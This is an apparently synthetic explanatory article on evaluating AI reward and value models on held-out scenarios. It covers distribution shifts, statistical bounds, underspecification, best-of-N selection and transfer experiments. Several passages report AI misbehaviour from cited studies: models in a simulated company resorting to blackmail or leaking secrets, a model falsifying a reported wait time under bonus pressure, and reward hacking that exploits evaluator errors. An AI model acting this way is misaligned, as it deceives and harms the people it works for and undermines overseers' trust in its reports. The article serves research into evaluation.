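# Testing AI value models on held-out scenarios, and the limit set by what humans can conceive

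## Value models and the ways to withhold scenarios from them

A value model is the part of an AI system that ranks options as better or worse. It can be a separate program that scores another system's outputs, or a disposition that a whole system acquired in training, such as a chat assistant that will say which of two treatments is better. Developers want these rankings to hold up in situations that nobody foresaw during training. They usually check this with a held-out test set, a collection of judged scenarios that they keep out of training and use only to measure the model. How much a good score means depends on how the withheld scenarios differ from the ones in training.

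### Reward models and assistants

A reward model takes a prompt and a candidate response and returns a single number. Developers train it on comparisons in which humans or other AI systems picked the better of two responses, and then use it to train a second model. The second model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) mention other uses, including filtering training data and picking the best of several responses at the time of use.

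An assistant normally gives no score, so testers have to infer its ranking from what it says or does. Malik and colleagues ran general assistants such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 on the same benchmark as the dedicated reward models. They tried two prompts on each assistant, one asking it to pick the best of four responses and the other asking it to rate each response separately, and reported the better result. An assistant's measured ranking therefore depends partly on how the tester elicits it, which is hardly an issue for a program that outputs a number.

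### From scores to preferences

The standard link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write *r*(*x*, *a*) for the score of option *a* in scenario *x*. The model gives the probability that a judge prefers *a* to *b* as

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients in equal need. Patient A never drank, while Patient B drank heavily for years and has since stopped. Option *a* is to give the kidney to Patient A, and option *b* is to draw lots. If a reward model scores *a* at 1.8 and *b* at 0.6, the difference is 1.2, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or about 0.77, that a judge would choose *a*. During training, the penalty for this pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. The penalty is 0.26 if the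 judge chose *a* and 1.46 if the judge chose *b*. Training adjusts the scores to make the average penalty small.

Pairwise accuracy, a cruder measure, is the share of pairs in which the value model ranks the judges' preferred option first. This pair counts as correct if the judges preferred *a* and as incorrect if they preferred *b*, regardless of the margin between the scores. Scores of 0.61 and 0.60 would be treated the same as 1.8 and 0.6, although the predicted probability would then be barely above one half. Guessing yields 50 percent accuracy on pairs. Malik and colleagues mostly use one good response and three bad ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25 percent and makes it easier to tell strong models apart.

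The formula uses only the differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, proves that adding the same amount to every option's score in a scenario therefore changes no predicted preference. If giving the kidney to Patient A scores 1.8, that means only that it ranks above an option scored 0.6 in the same scenario, not that it is good. This is one reason evaluators test reward models on held-out pairs instead of reading their raw scores.

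The formula also relies on simplifying assumptions about people's preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them, including that preferences are never circular, that a single number captures them, and that it doesn't matter which annotator judges. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. The last one fails, for example, when one doctor cares most about years of life gained and another cares most about equal treatment.

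More fundamentally, comparisons do not show why one option won. In a medical example from Zhao, a rater prefers a cautious answer that admits uncertainty to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution against brevity, or how the same rater would compare two longer answers. Many scoring rules fit the same labels and differ only on cases the labels do not cover. Deliberately withholding scenarios can show which kind of rule the model has learned.

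### One ordinary split and three deliberate ones

For decades, researchers tested language systems on a randomly chosen part of the data that they had held out from training, according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers. In this ordinary held-out split, training and test scenarios come from the same pool, so the individual cases differ but not in any systematic way. In a deliberate split, the experimenter picks a property of the scenarios and a rule that uses it to assign each scenario to training or to the test. This creates a distribution shift, a known difference between the scenarios the model learned from and those it has to judge.

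The medical vignettes in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) can illustrate this. In each vignette, two patients need the same scarce treatment, and Patient B has a habit that may have harmed their health. The kidney cases cover four habits (drinking, drugs, smoking and poor diet), each with one version where Patient B stopped after diagnosis and one where they continued. Other vignettes vary whether Patient B knew of the risk, and two further sets involve lung cancer treatment and hip replacement. Hosseini and colleagues used the vignettes to question finished models and did not train any models on them, so the splits below are hypothetical.

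| Split | What the model trains on | What the test contains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A random nine tenths of all vignettes | The remaining tenth |
| By domain | Kidney and lung cancer cases | Hip replacement cases |
| By combination | Seven of the eight pairings of habit and stopped or continued | Patients who took drugs and have stopped |
| By scenario type | Ratings of how responsible a patient is | Decisions about who gets the kidney |

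The ordinary split would expose a model that had merely memorized its training cases, but not one that relied on a shortcut that works throughout the pool. Hupkes and colleagues cite an example from tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The annotators who wrote contradictory sentences had used negation so often that a model could get many answers right without looking at the first sentence. A random split leaves such a habit equally common in the training and withheld cases. Similarly, if the preferred option were the longer one in most pairs in the medical pool, a model that ranked only by length would do well on the withheld tenth.

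Withholding a domain, meaning a subject area, removes the cues that belong to it. The hip cases are a useful test because smoking has nothing to do with the underlying arthritis and only complicates recovery from surgery, whereas in the kidney and lung cases it contributes to the disease. A model that had learned "smokers brought this on themselves" would wrongly apply that verdict to the hip patients. If the experimenter had withheld the lung cancer cases instead, the same flawed rule would probably have passed, because smoking has the same role there as in the kidney cases. "Domain" has no precise definition, as Hupkes and colleagues admit, and two domain splits with the same label can differ a great deal in difficulty.

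Testers may also blame the model for something it could not have known. If the judges themselves apply a different standard to hip surgery than to transplants, the right answers change along with the subject. Hupkes and colleagues distinguish a shift in the inputs alone from a shift in the relation between inputs and answers. Their example of the second kind is the phrase "it doesn't run", which may be a complaint about software and praise for mascara. Either kind of shift could cause a low score on the hip cases, and the score alone is not enough to determine which one did.

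A split by combination withholds scenarios whose elements all appear in training, but never together. The model has seen drug users who carried on, and drinkers, smokers and poor eaters who stopped, but no drug users who stopped. If it has learned that stopping reduces blame, it should apply this to drugs as well. If it has instead learned a separate verdict for each pairing, or an association between drugs and blame strong enough to outweigh everything else, this will show in its verdicts on the withheld scenarios. Language researchers call the ability being tested compositional generalization, the systematic recombination of elements already learned.

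Combinations can also be left out unintentionally. In the vignettes that vary knowledge of the risk, Patient B has always stopped the habit, so the set contains no patient who lacked access to the information and then continued after diagnosis. Crossing four habits with two outcomes and three levels of knowledge gives 24 cells, and each further yes-or-no feature doubles the number. A training set of realistic size leaves most of these cells empty.

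Withholding a scenario type keeps the subject and the features but changes the form of the situation, here from rating responsibility to allocating a kidney. This can reveal that a model's judgment doesn't carry over from one kind of question to another. Hosseini and colleagues found such a contrast in 19 configurations of existing models. The models rated patients' responsibility for their habits almost exactly as people did (4.43 versus 4.42 on a five-point scale). Yet most chose to allocate the kidney at random, while 67.6 percent of the human participants gave it to Patient A. The first result gives little reason to expect the second. The difference may not be a failure, because the models also said that allocation by behavior would be unfair, and Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus that people are right to allocate that way.

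### Held out of which stage?

Modern language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a vast collection. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which may include the preference comparisons behind a reward model. Removing hip cases from the fine-tuning data does not remove them from the pretraining data, which may include orthopedic journals, patient forums and essays on whether surgeons should turn smokers away. Hupkes and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which stages a shift lies between. They add that developers of large models often do not publish the training data, so outsiders frequently assume a shift they cannot check.

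*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for studying how fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can lead it to behave badly elsewhere. The researchers assign every test item to one of 15 subject areas and drop the items that share a subject with the fine-tuning data. For example, they don't test a model fine-tuned on insecure code with requests for malware. This rule doesn't cover pretraining data, so they also run the same items on the model before fine-tuning and report the change, since the effects of pretraining are present in both measurements.

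Using newer test material does not fully solve the problem either. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), which studies forecasting models rather than value models, reports that familiarity from pretraining can persist on data that postdate the training. The effect is modest, with a correlation of −0.13, and the evidence comes from one training collection and one matching domain. The paper treats the result as an association, not a demonstrated mechanism. Still, using new hip cases would not make hip surgery a new subject.

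Testing a model on scenarios withheld only from fine-tuning can still show whether the preferences developers trained into it on some subjects extend to other concepts it learned in pretraining, but not how it would judge an entirely new subject.

### Where the correct answers come from

Malik and colleagues wrote small functions to check whether answers followed instructions such as "answer without the letter u". For mathematics, they used majority voting among model answers and then checked every item by hand. For factual accuracy, they required two language models to agree. For safety, they relied on written rubrics and human annotation.

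No verifier exists for who should get a kidney, so the answers are human judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that such labels are not ground truth in the way that mathematical labels are. People judge under instructions, within a culture and often in a hurry. Reasonable annotators may disagree, and they may reward confident wrong answers. In the kidney data, a model that always chose Patient A would match only about two in three of the individual human answers, and it would be a mistake to count the remaining third as errors.

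The available human judgments can also limit what researchers can test. Hosseini and colleagues took their human answers for the kidney cases from an earlier study, whose participants were mainly Western and educated. No human answers existed for their lung and hip questions, so they could compare the models across those domains but not with people. Anyone running the hip split in the table would first have to recruit people to answer the hip questions.

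### Verdicts and conduct

A verdict is a model's statement or score about which option is better. Conduct is what the model itself does. A reward model gives only verdicts, though these shape the conduct of any model developers train with it. An assistant has both, and tests differ in which they score. In the medical example, a tester could ask an assistant which patient should come first, or give it control of the waiting list and see whom it moves up. A stated intention falls between verdict and conduct. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses the same dilemma for the questions "Is it right to report?" and "Do you report?" and treats the answers as separate measurements.

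The distinction matters because a model can act against its own judgment. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) posed each scenario twice, once about a third person and once with the model in that person's place. The language models Claude and GPT each wrote half of the scenarios. In one, a hospital administrator named Dana has to report an average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes, but her job is funded by a bonus that requires a figure below 30. The open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged the honest entry right, but when acting as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Part of such a gap may come from the format, because the model could reason before judging but had to choose its action with a single letter, and letting it reason about the stakes first reduced the violations. The format cannot explain the whole gap, since the model violated its own judgment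 more often than in matched scenarios without the pressure. The method detected no gap in three of the five models compared.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a starker case in which models in a simulated company, given access to email and confidential information, sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets to competitors, although they do well on ordinary tests of judgment. High accuracy on withheld verdicts is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act. Conduct scores can also mislead, since a model may act badly because it misunderstood the task or well because it refused to do anything. Domingues and colleagues, who score responses rather than verdicts, therefore also track capability, coherence and refusals.

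In all these tests, a person, or a language model following a person's instructions, wrote the scenario. Where the answer is a human judgment, somebody also understood the options well enough to compare them. This raises the questions of what success on withheld domains, combinations and scenario types shows about other cases that humans can write and judge, and whether it shows anything about options that no human could conceive.

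## Theory: what a score on held-out scenarios supports

Testers can use a held-out score to infer how a value model would perform on unseen scenarios only if they assume something about how those scenarios relate to the tested ones. In the simplest case, they draw the test scenarios at random from a large pool and want to know how the model would perform on the rest.

### Sampling error

Suppose a value model has a pairwise accuracy of 90 percent on 2,000 held-out scenarios. A different 2,000 from the same pool would have given a slightly different figure. Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, limits how far the measured accuracy *p̂* is likely to fall from the true accuracy *p* on the whole pool. For *n* independent scenarios, each scored right or wrong,

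$$P(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / (2*n*)), which is 0.030 for 2,000 scenarios. The tester can therefore put the true accuracy between 87 and 93 percent, by a method that is wrong at most one time in 20. Halving the margin requires four times as many scenarios.

The inequality holds for any sample size and any true accuracy, so its margin is wide. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the usual large-sample approximation, which would give a margin of about 1.3 points here. He treats test questions as random draws from a hypothetical "super-population" of questions, and both margins apply only to that population. If the testers drew from a pool of kidney vignettes, the result applies only to kidney vignettes, and adding another 10,000 of them would not extend it to hip surgery.

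The scenarios may also not be independent, because test writers often produce them in batches. Miller cites DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model's answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, and allowing for this made the standard error 3.05 times as large as treating the questions as independent. The test was about as informative as 1,030 independent questions.

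Scenarios from one domain form a batch in the same sense. Suppose the 2,000 scenarios are spread evenly over 12 domains, and the results within a domain have a correlation of 0.05. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of scenarios by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number per domain and *ρ* is the correlation. The 2,000 scenarios then give about as much information about accuracy across domains in general as 215 independent ones would. Writing more scenarios for the same 12 domains cannot raise this number above 240.

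### Counting domains instead of scenarios

If the claim is about new domains, it makes sense to count domains. Suppose the testers decide in advance that a model passes a domain if its accuracy there is at least 80 percent. Let *q* be the share of all domains in which it would fail. The probability that 12 randomly chosen domains all pass is (1 − *q*)^12. This falls to 5 percent when

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22$$

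A model that passes all 12 tested domains might still fail in up to 22 percent of domains, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that upper bound below 5 percent would require passing 59 domains with no failures, and lowering it to 1 percent would require 299.

The number of scenarios per domain does not appear in this formula, but it affects how confidently we can say that the model passed a given domain. With 167 independent scenarios, Hoeffding's margin is about 10 points, so a model that scores 85 percent could have a true accuracy of 75 percent. Testing more scenarios per domain would narrow that margin but would not change the 22 percent.

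The calculation assumes that the next domain comes from the same process that produced the tested ones. It also assumes that nobody used the 12 results to revise the model, since reusing a test creates statistical problems. The first assumption is hard to defend. Nobody has a list of all domains from which to draw at random, so testers pick subjects for which they can find judges and reasonably settled answers. If the well-studied subjects are also the easier ones, 22 percent is too optimistic. Dividing medicine into 12 specialties wouldn't help, because 12 passes would then support a claim about other medical specialties but not about criminal justice.

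### A bound for one particular new domain

When testers know which new domain matters to them, they can ask how similar it is to the tested ones instead of assuming it was drawn at random. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a well-known bound based on such similarity for yes-or-no classification. Pairwise comparison fits this format if the input is a scenario with two options and the question is whether the first option is better.

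Let *S* be the source domain, where judged examples exist, and *T* the target domain. Let *h* be the trained model and *H* the class of all rules from which training could have picked. Write ε_S(*h*) and ε_T(*h*) for the model's error rates in the two domains. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H \Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

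| Term | Meaning | What testers need to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| ε_S(*h*) | The model's error rate in the source domain | Judged source scenarios |
| ½ *d* | The largest difference between the domains in how often any two rules in *H* disagree with each other | Scenarios from both domains, which nobody has to judge |
| λ | The source error plus the target error of the one rule in *H* that minimizes this sum | Judged scenarios from both domains |

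The proof compares the model with the rule behind λ, which I'll call the best shared rule.

If the model errs on a target scenario, either the shared rule errs there too or the model and the rule disagree. They disagree in the target domain at most ½ *d* more often than in the source domain. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding the model's source error, the shared rule's error in both domains, and ½ *d* gives the bound.

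In an example with invented numbers, kidney cases are the source and hip cases are the target. If ½ *d* is 0.10 and λ is 0.05, a model that errs on 8 percent of kidney cases errs on at most 23 percent of hip cases. If λ is 0.40 instead, the limit is 58 percent, a higher error rate than guessing would give.

Without judged hip cases, testers cannot directly measure ε_T(*h*) or estimate λ, since λ includes an error rate on hip cases. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the relevant case for their theory and point out that if λ is large, training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good target model. Conclusions about the target therefore depend heavily on the assumption that one rule serves both domains, which testers cannot check using the source score.

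The bound is also less informative for flexible models. A rich class *H* may well contain a rule that applies one standard to kidneys and another to hips, which keeps λ small even if the judges' standards differ. But such a class also contains pairs of rules that agree on every kidney case and disagree on every hip case. These pairs push ½ *d* up to 1, and the bound then allows any error rate. The finite-sample correction is also large, because it depends on the VC dimension of *H*, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Even for a VC dimension of 1,000, which is tiny for a neural network, reducing the correction to 0.1 takes about 60 million unjudged scenarios from each domain. For large models, the bound is mainly useful for identifying what one has to assume.

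Zhao proves a starker result for targets that include situations with no counterpart in the source. For example, two worlds could have identical judgments about kidneys and opposite judgments about hips. Training on kidney cases would produce the same model in both worlds, so the model would be wrong about hips in at least one of them. The proof puts no restriction on the target judgments, whereas real moral judgments about kidneys and hips are surely related. But we can't tell from the kidney data how closely they are related.

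### Equal scores, different models

The pairs of rules that agree in one domain and disagree in another also arise in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on an ordinary held-out split. The model it returns may then depend on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines a network's random starting values.

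They illustrate the problem with a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the length of an infection. A disease with a transmission rate of 0.3 per day and ten-day infections grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with a rate of 0.7 and two-day infections. Someone looking only at early case counts could not distinguish the two diseases. Yet in this model, the ten-day disease peaks with about 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the two-day disease with less than 5 percent.

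D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in trained networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On the ordinary test, accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread is the evidence for underspecification, because all the copies had the same design and training data. The lower average could simply mean that pixelated images are harder.

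One of their medical experiments resembles a test on a held-out domain. They trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on a type of camera not used in training. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the ordinary test. Two copies gave about equally reliable probabilities on four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one. In a language experiment, models that scored nearly the same at judging whether sentences have similar meanings differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions.

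Reward models show the same pattern. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 with similar accuracy on familiar data and found that they disagreed on unfamiliar data. Pairs from different pretraining runs agreed less than pairs from the same run.

An ordinary score is sometimes informative about performance under other conditions. Among copies of a larger image classifier that D'Amour and colleagues tested, those with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to do better on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings (a rank correlation of 0.47). But among 1,000 genetic risk models, accuracy on British participants was only weakly related to accuracy on others (0.135). A value model's pass on a withheld domain therefore applies only to the particular model tested. If the developers retrain it with a new seed, they need to test it again, even if its ordinary score hasn't changed.

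### Searching for high scores

So far the error rate has been for scenarios and options drawn at random. But developers often generate many options and use a value model to keep the one with the highest score, and rare errors then matter much more.

Suppose that for every 1,000 options there is on average one terrible option that the value model rates above all the good ones, and that it ranks everything else perfectly. A random pair contains such an option about 0.2 percent of the time, so pairwise accuracy is 99.8 percent. On a test of 2,000 pairs, the model would make about four mistakes. But if a system searches 1,000 independently drawn options, the probability that it meets at least one terrible option is

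$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

and whenever it meets one, it picks it. With 10 options the probability is about 1 percent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 percent. The value model is the same in each case.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyze this procedure, known as best-of-*N* selection. Let *u* be an option's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let *Q*(*u*) be the average true quality of options at that rank. The expected true quality of the option selected from *N* candidates is

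$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

As *N* grows, the weight *N u*^(*N*−1) concentrates near *u* = 1. With 64 candidates, about half the weight lies above the 99th percentile, so a fault confined to the top 1 percent of scores can dominate the result while barely changing the average over all options.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-*N* selection, for every *N*. If the model makes even rare errors, selection can go wrong, and how badly depends on how large those errors get. Gui and colleagues consider scores that equal the true quality plus an independent random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, more search never lowers the expected quality. If very large errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), the highest scores eventually depend only on luck, and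 selection does no better than picking at random. Average accuracy does not reliably distinguish the harmless cases from the harmful ones. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, where errors were larger for worse options, more search lowered quality even though the ranking accuracy was 0.828.

Results on real data were better. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models, with 32 responses per prompt, and found that failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate experiment, they hid the questions from a reward model scoring answers to mathematics problems. The share of correct answers was highest with 4 candidates and 6 points lower with 256. These results apply only up to the numbers of candidates tested. An error that affects one response in 1,000 appears in about 3 percent of pools of 32, so a system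 that searches thousands of options could encounter errors that the 32-response test was unlikely to find.

Averaging several value models helps if their errors differ. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that averaging does not reduce an error all the models share, and that nobody can detect such an error from the models' scores alone. If every model adds a point for a confident tone, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers were a point better. Finding the error requires an outside measure of quality. When the question is who should get a kidney, that measure is usually more human judgment, which may have the same bias.

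Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the winning candidate's score is expected to overstate its quality after a search. If errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, apart from any constant offset. The limit is about 3.7 standard deviations of the error for 1,000 candidates and about 5.3 for a million. The bound also holds for a search that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, but only if the errors still meet the same condition given everything the search has already found. Training a model against a reward model makes that condition harder to meet, because the training also reinforces any high-scoring mistakes.

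### What failures and passes establish

Suppose a developer claims that a value model is at least 90 percent accurate in every medical domain. If the model gets only 70 percent of 167 independent hip cases right, Hoeffding's margin puts its true accuracy on such cases below 81 percent, and the claim is false however well the model did in other domains. The testers need to check that the judges' answers are sound and that the hip cases are a fair sample, but they need no theory of how hip surgery relates to other domains.

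A failure refutes only claims that rule it out. If a model fails one domain out of 12, its failure rate across domains drawn from the same process could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 34 percent (each limit taken separately at 95 percent confidence). The result refutes the claim that the model works in all domains, but not the claim that it works in most.

A pass supports a claim to the extent that a failure would have been likely under the alternatives. Suppose a tester starts out thinking it equally likely that a model works in every domain and that it fails in a random tenth of them. A model of the second kind would pass in all of 12 randomly chosen domains 28 percent of the time, so 12 passes raise the probability that the model works everywhere from 50 to 78 percent. A single failure would have lowered it to zero. If the alternative is instead a model that works in every domain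 testers can draw from and fails only elsewhere, for instance on options that no human can judge, it is certain to pass all 12, and the probability stays at 50 percent.

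## Experiments with reward models tested outside their training domains

Reward models are convenient for testing whether judgments transfer between domains, because a test needs only some responses and a record of which one is better. Since 2023, researchers have run such tests across subjects, datasets and users with different tastes. The scores vary widely, and the reason for a low score is often hard to determine.

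### Transfer between subjects

Some tasks are too difficult for people to judge, so developers might train a reward model only on examples that people can check reliably and hope that its judgments extend to the rest. Nobody can directly check whether they do. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) therefore built 69 distribution shifts as analogies with known answers, such as training on easy mathematics and testing on hard mathematics. In most of the experiments, they fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, a 2023 language model, to pick which of two responses better followed an instruction.

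They called many of the shifts "extreme", meaning that the training and test datasets had little in common. Models often transferred well across these shifts. A model trained on Python programming problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84 percent of the time (a table in the same paper gives 90 percent), where guessing would give 50. A model trained on easy Raven's matrices, which are visual pattern-completion puzzles, reached 75 percent on much harder ones.

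These results could mean that the models had learned what it means to follow an instruction. To check this, Clymer and colleagues also built "probing" shifts, in which a model relying on a specific wrong rule would pick the wrong response. One test dataset offered rewards for disobedience. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids answering in capitals, but offers $100 for doing so. A model trained on a mixture of general instructions and exam questions preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offered money for them.

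Models that transferred well between subjects also did badly on probing tests. Training on Python problems gave 59 percent accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 42 percent on questions whose instructions asked for a wrong answer. A model trained on Raven's matrices got only 13 percent right on trick questions that tempt people into a quick mistake. That is far below guessing, so the model consistently favored the wrong answers. Models trained on the target tasks scored 94 to 100 percent, so the tasks were not too hard for them.

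### Why predictable text can pass for good judgment

To find out what the models had learned instead, Clymer and colleagues compared them with a simple rule that involves no fine-tuning. The rule picks the response that the original language model finds more predictable. For a prompt *x* and a response made up of the tokens (words or parts of words) *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, it computes the average log probability

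$$L(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(r_i \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

and picks the response with the higher value. Researchers call such text low-perplexity, perplexity being e^(−*L*).

Across the 69 shifts, the fine-tuned model tended to do well where this rule did well (a correlation of 0.7). It picked the more predictable response, as the rule does, in 70 percent of test examples, and the correct response, which it was trained to pick, in only 66 percent.

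A reward model that prefers predictable text can appear to have good judgment, because there are many ways to get an answer wrong and few ways to get it right, which usually makes the right answer easier to predict. On the training datasets of the extreme shifts, choosing the more predictable response was right 78 percent of the time. A reward model that had learned only this preference would seem to have learned a standard that applies to programming, history and cooking alike. It would fail where the good response is unusual, for example when somebody asks for a false answer or turns down $100. Moral judgments could have the same problem. If most writing about transplants takes one view of heavy drinkers, a model could match the judges on conventional cases by choosing the familiar verdict. Testing it on new subjects would not reveal this as long as the judges also gave the familiar verdict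 there.

The cause of the overlap is less clear. If the models had learned from the training data that predictable responses are better, they should have relied on predictability most where it had worked best in training. Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship of this kind (0.2). When they trained on datasets in which the predictable response was usually wrong, the link between the model's accuracy and the rule's disappeared but did not reverse. They suggest that fine-tuning may instead make models rely on features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable persona, which happen to correlate with low perplexity, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

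Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate on the extreme shifts but not, on average, on the probing ones, and their errors overlapped more with the rule's. These models are small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for larger ones.

The paper then compared seven ways of adapting LLaMA-30B on 15 of the hardest shifts, nine extreme and six probing. The best, Mass Mean Shift, doesn't change the model's weights. It takes the average difference between the model's internal activations for good and bad responses, and checks whether the difference between two new responses points the same way. On a scale where the predictability rule scores 0 and a model trained on the target data scores about 48, Mass Mean Shift scored 12 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 4. Mass Mean Shift was still close to guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 shifts. When the training and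 test data came from the same dataset, ordinary fine-tuning scored 94 percent and Mass Mean Shift 86 percent, so a developer who tested them only that way would have picked the method that transferred less well.

For most of the shifts examined, including 6 target examples among 650 training examples completely changed the result. This is encouraging for developers who know what their training data lacks, but it also means that a few accidentally included examples can invalidate a test on a withheld domain. Length was an exception. A model trained on data in which the shorter response was better kept favoring short responses even when the longer response was better in a tenth of its examples.

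### Transfer between preference datasets

Clymer and colleagues mostly paired clearly good responses with clearly bad ones, many of them written by ChatGPT. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used datasets that developers train reward models on. Three concern helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three concern harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained on one dataset, then tested on its held-out split and on the other two datasets in its group.

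The experiments also varied the source of the training labels. A weak teacher, a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters, learns from the correct labels on half of the training data. For each pair of responses in the other half, it then estimates the probability that one is better than the other. A strong student with 8 billion parameters learns only from those estimates. This setup imitates people supervising a system more capable than they are.

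The pairwise accuracies below are for Llama models and average three training runs.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher, trained on HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 52.96 | 63.89 |
| Strong student, teacher's labels | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
| Strong student, teacher's labels and regularizer | 77.60 | 61.15 | 71.82 |
| Strong model, correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |
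| Strong model, correct labels from the dataset in the column | 79.34 | 72.64 | 77.31 |

Le and colleagues summarize such results with three metrics. Let *A*_w(*S*, *E*) be the accuracy of the teacher trained on source dataset *S* and tested on dataset *E*, and let *A*_m(*S*, *E*) be the same for the student. For a target dataset *T*,

$$\text{WRG} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S)$$

$$\text{AOG} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)$$

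$$\text{NTS} = \text{AOG} - \max\bigl(0,\; A_w(S,S) - A_m(S,S)\bigr)$$

Weak-to-Strong Raw Gain (WRG) is the student's improvement over its teacher on the source dataset, and Absolute OOD Gain (AOG) is its improvement on a dataset that neither has seen. The Net Transfer Score (NTS) is the AOG minus any loss on the source dataset. The student in the second row has a WRG of 1.71. Its AOG on Anthropic Helpful is 1.46, and its NTS is the same because it lost nothing on the source dataset.

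NTS matters for methods that improve results on one dataset at the expense of another. In SEAM, the strong model writes rationales to help the weak model label the data. The student reached 62.91 percent on Anthropic Helpful but fell to 58.36 percent on HelpSteer3. SEAM's AOG is high, at 9.95, but its NTS is −5.72.

All three metrics compare the student with its teacher, so they can look good when both perform poorly, and the raw accuracies are needed as well. For example, the student with a positive AOG of 1.46 was right on only 54 percent of Anthropic Helpful pairs, barely better than guessing.

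The results also show that the change of dataset lowered scores more than the teacher's mistakes did. Even with correct HelpSteer3 labels, the strong model scored nearly 12 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than one trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. Over all 24 combinations of source, target and model family, the average shortfall was 5.22 points with correct labels, and using the teacher's labels instead added 1.15 points.

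The regularizer in the third row, which Le and colleagues call ANCHOR, is meant to preserve general features from pretraining, which fine-tuning on one dataset may overwrite with features that are useful only for that dataset. ANCHOR keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and adds a penalty when the student's internal representation of a response moves too far from the copy's. The penalty has to be light, because heavier ones lowered accuracy on both the source and the targets.

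ANCHOR reduced the extra shortfall caused by the teacher's labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. In the table, it raised the student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful to about the level achieved with correct HelpSteer3 labels. It could do little about the other 5.22 points, and it did not help everywhere. When the Llama student was trained on Anthropic Helpful and tested on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR lowered its accuracy from 68.85 to 66.34 percent. With Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, the student with ANCHOR scored 56.82 percent on Anthropic Helpful, below its teacher's 59.43, and changing the strength or location of the penalty did not fix this. Training the student on correct labels gave only 58.40 percent, so the large model transferred worse than the small one even when it wasn't trained on a teacher's errors.

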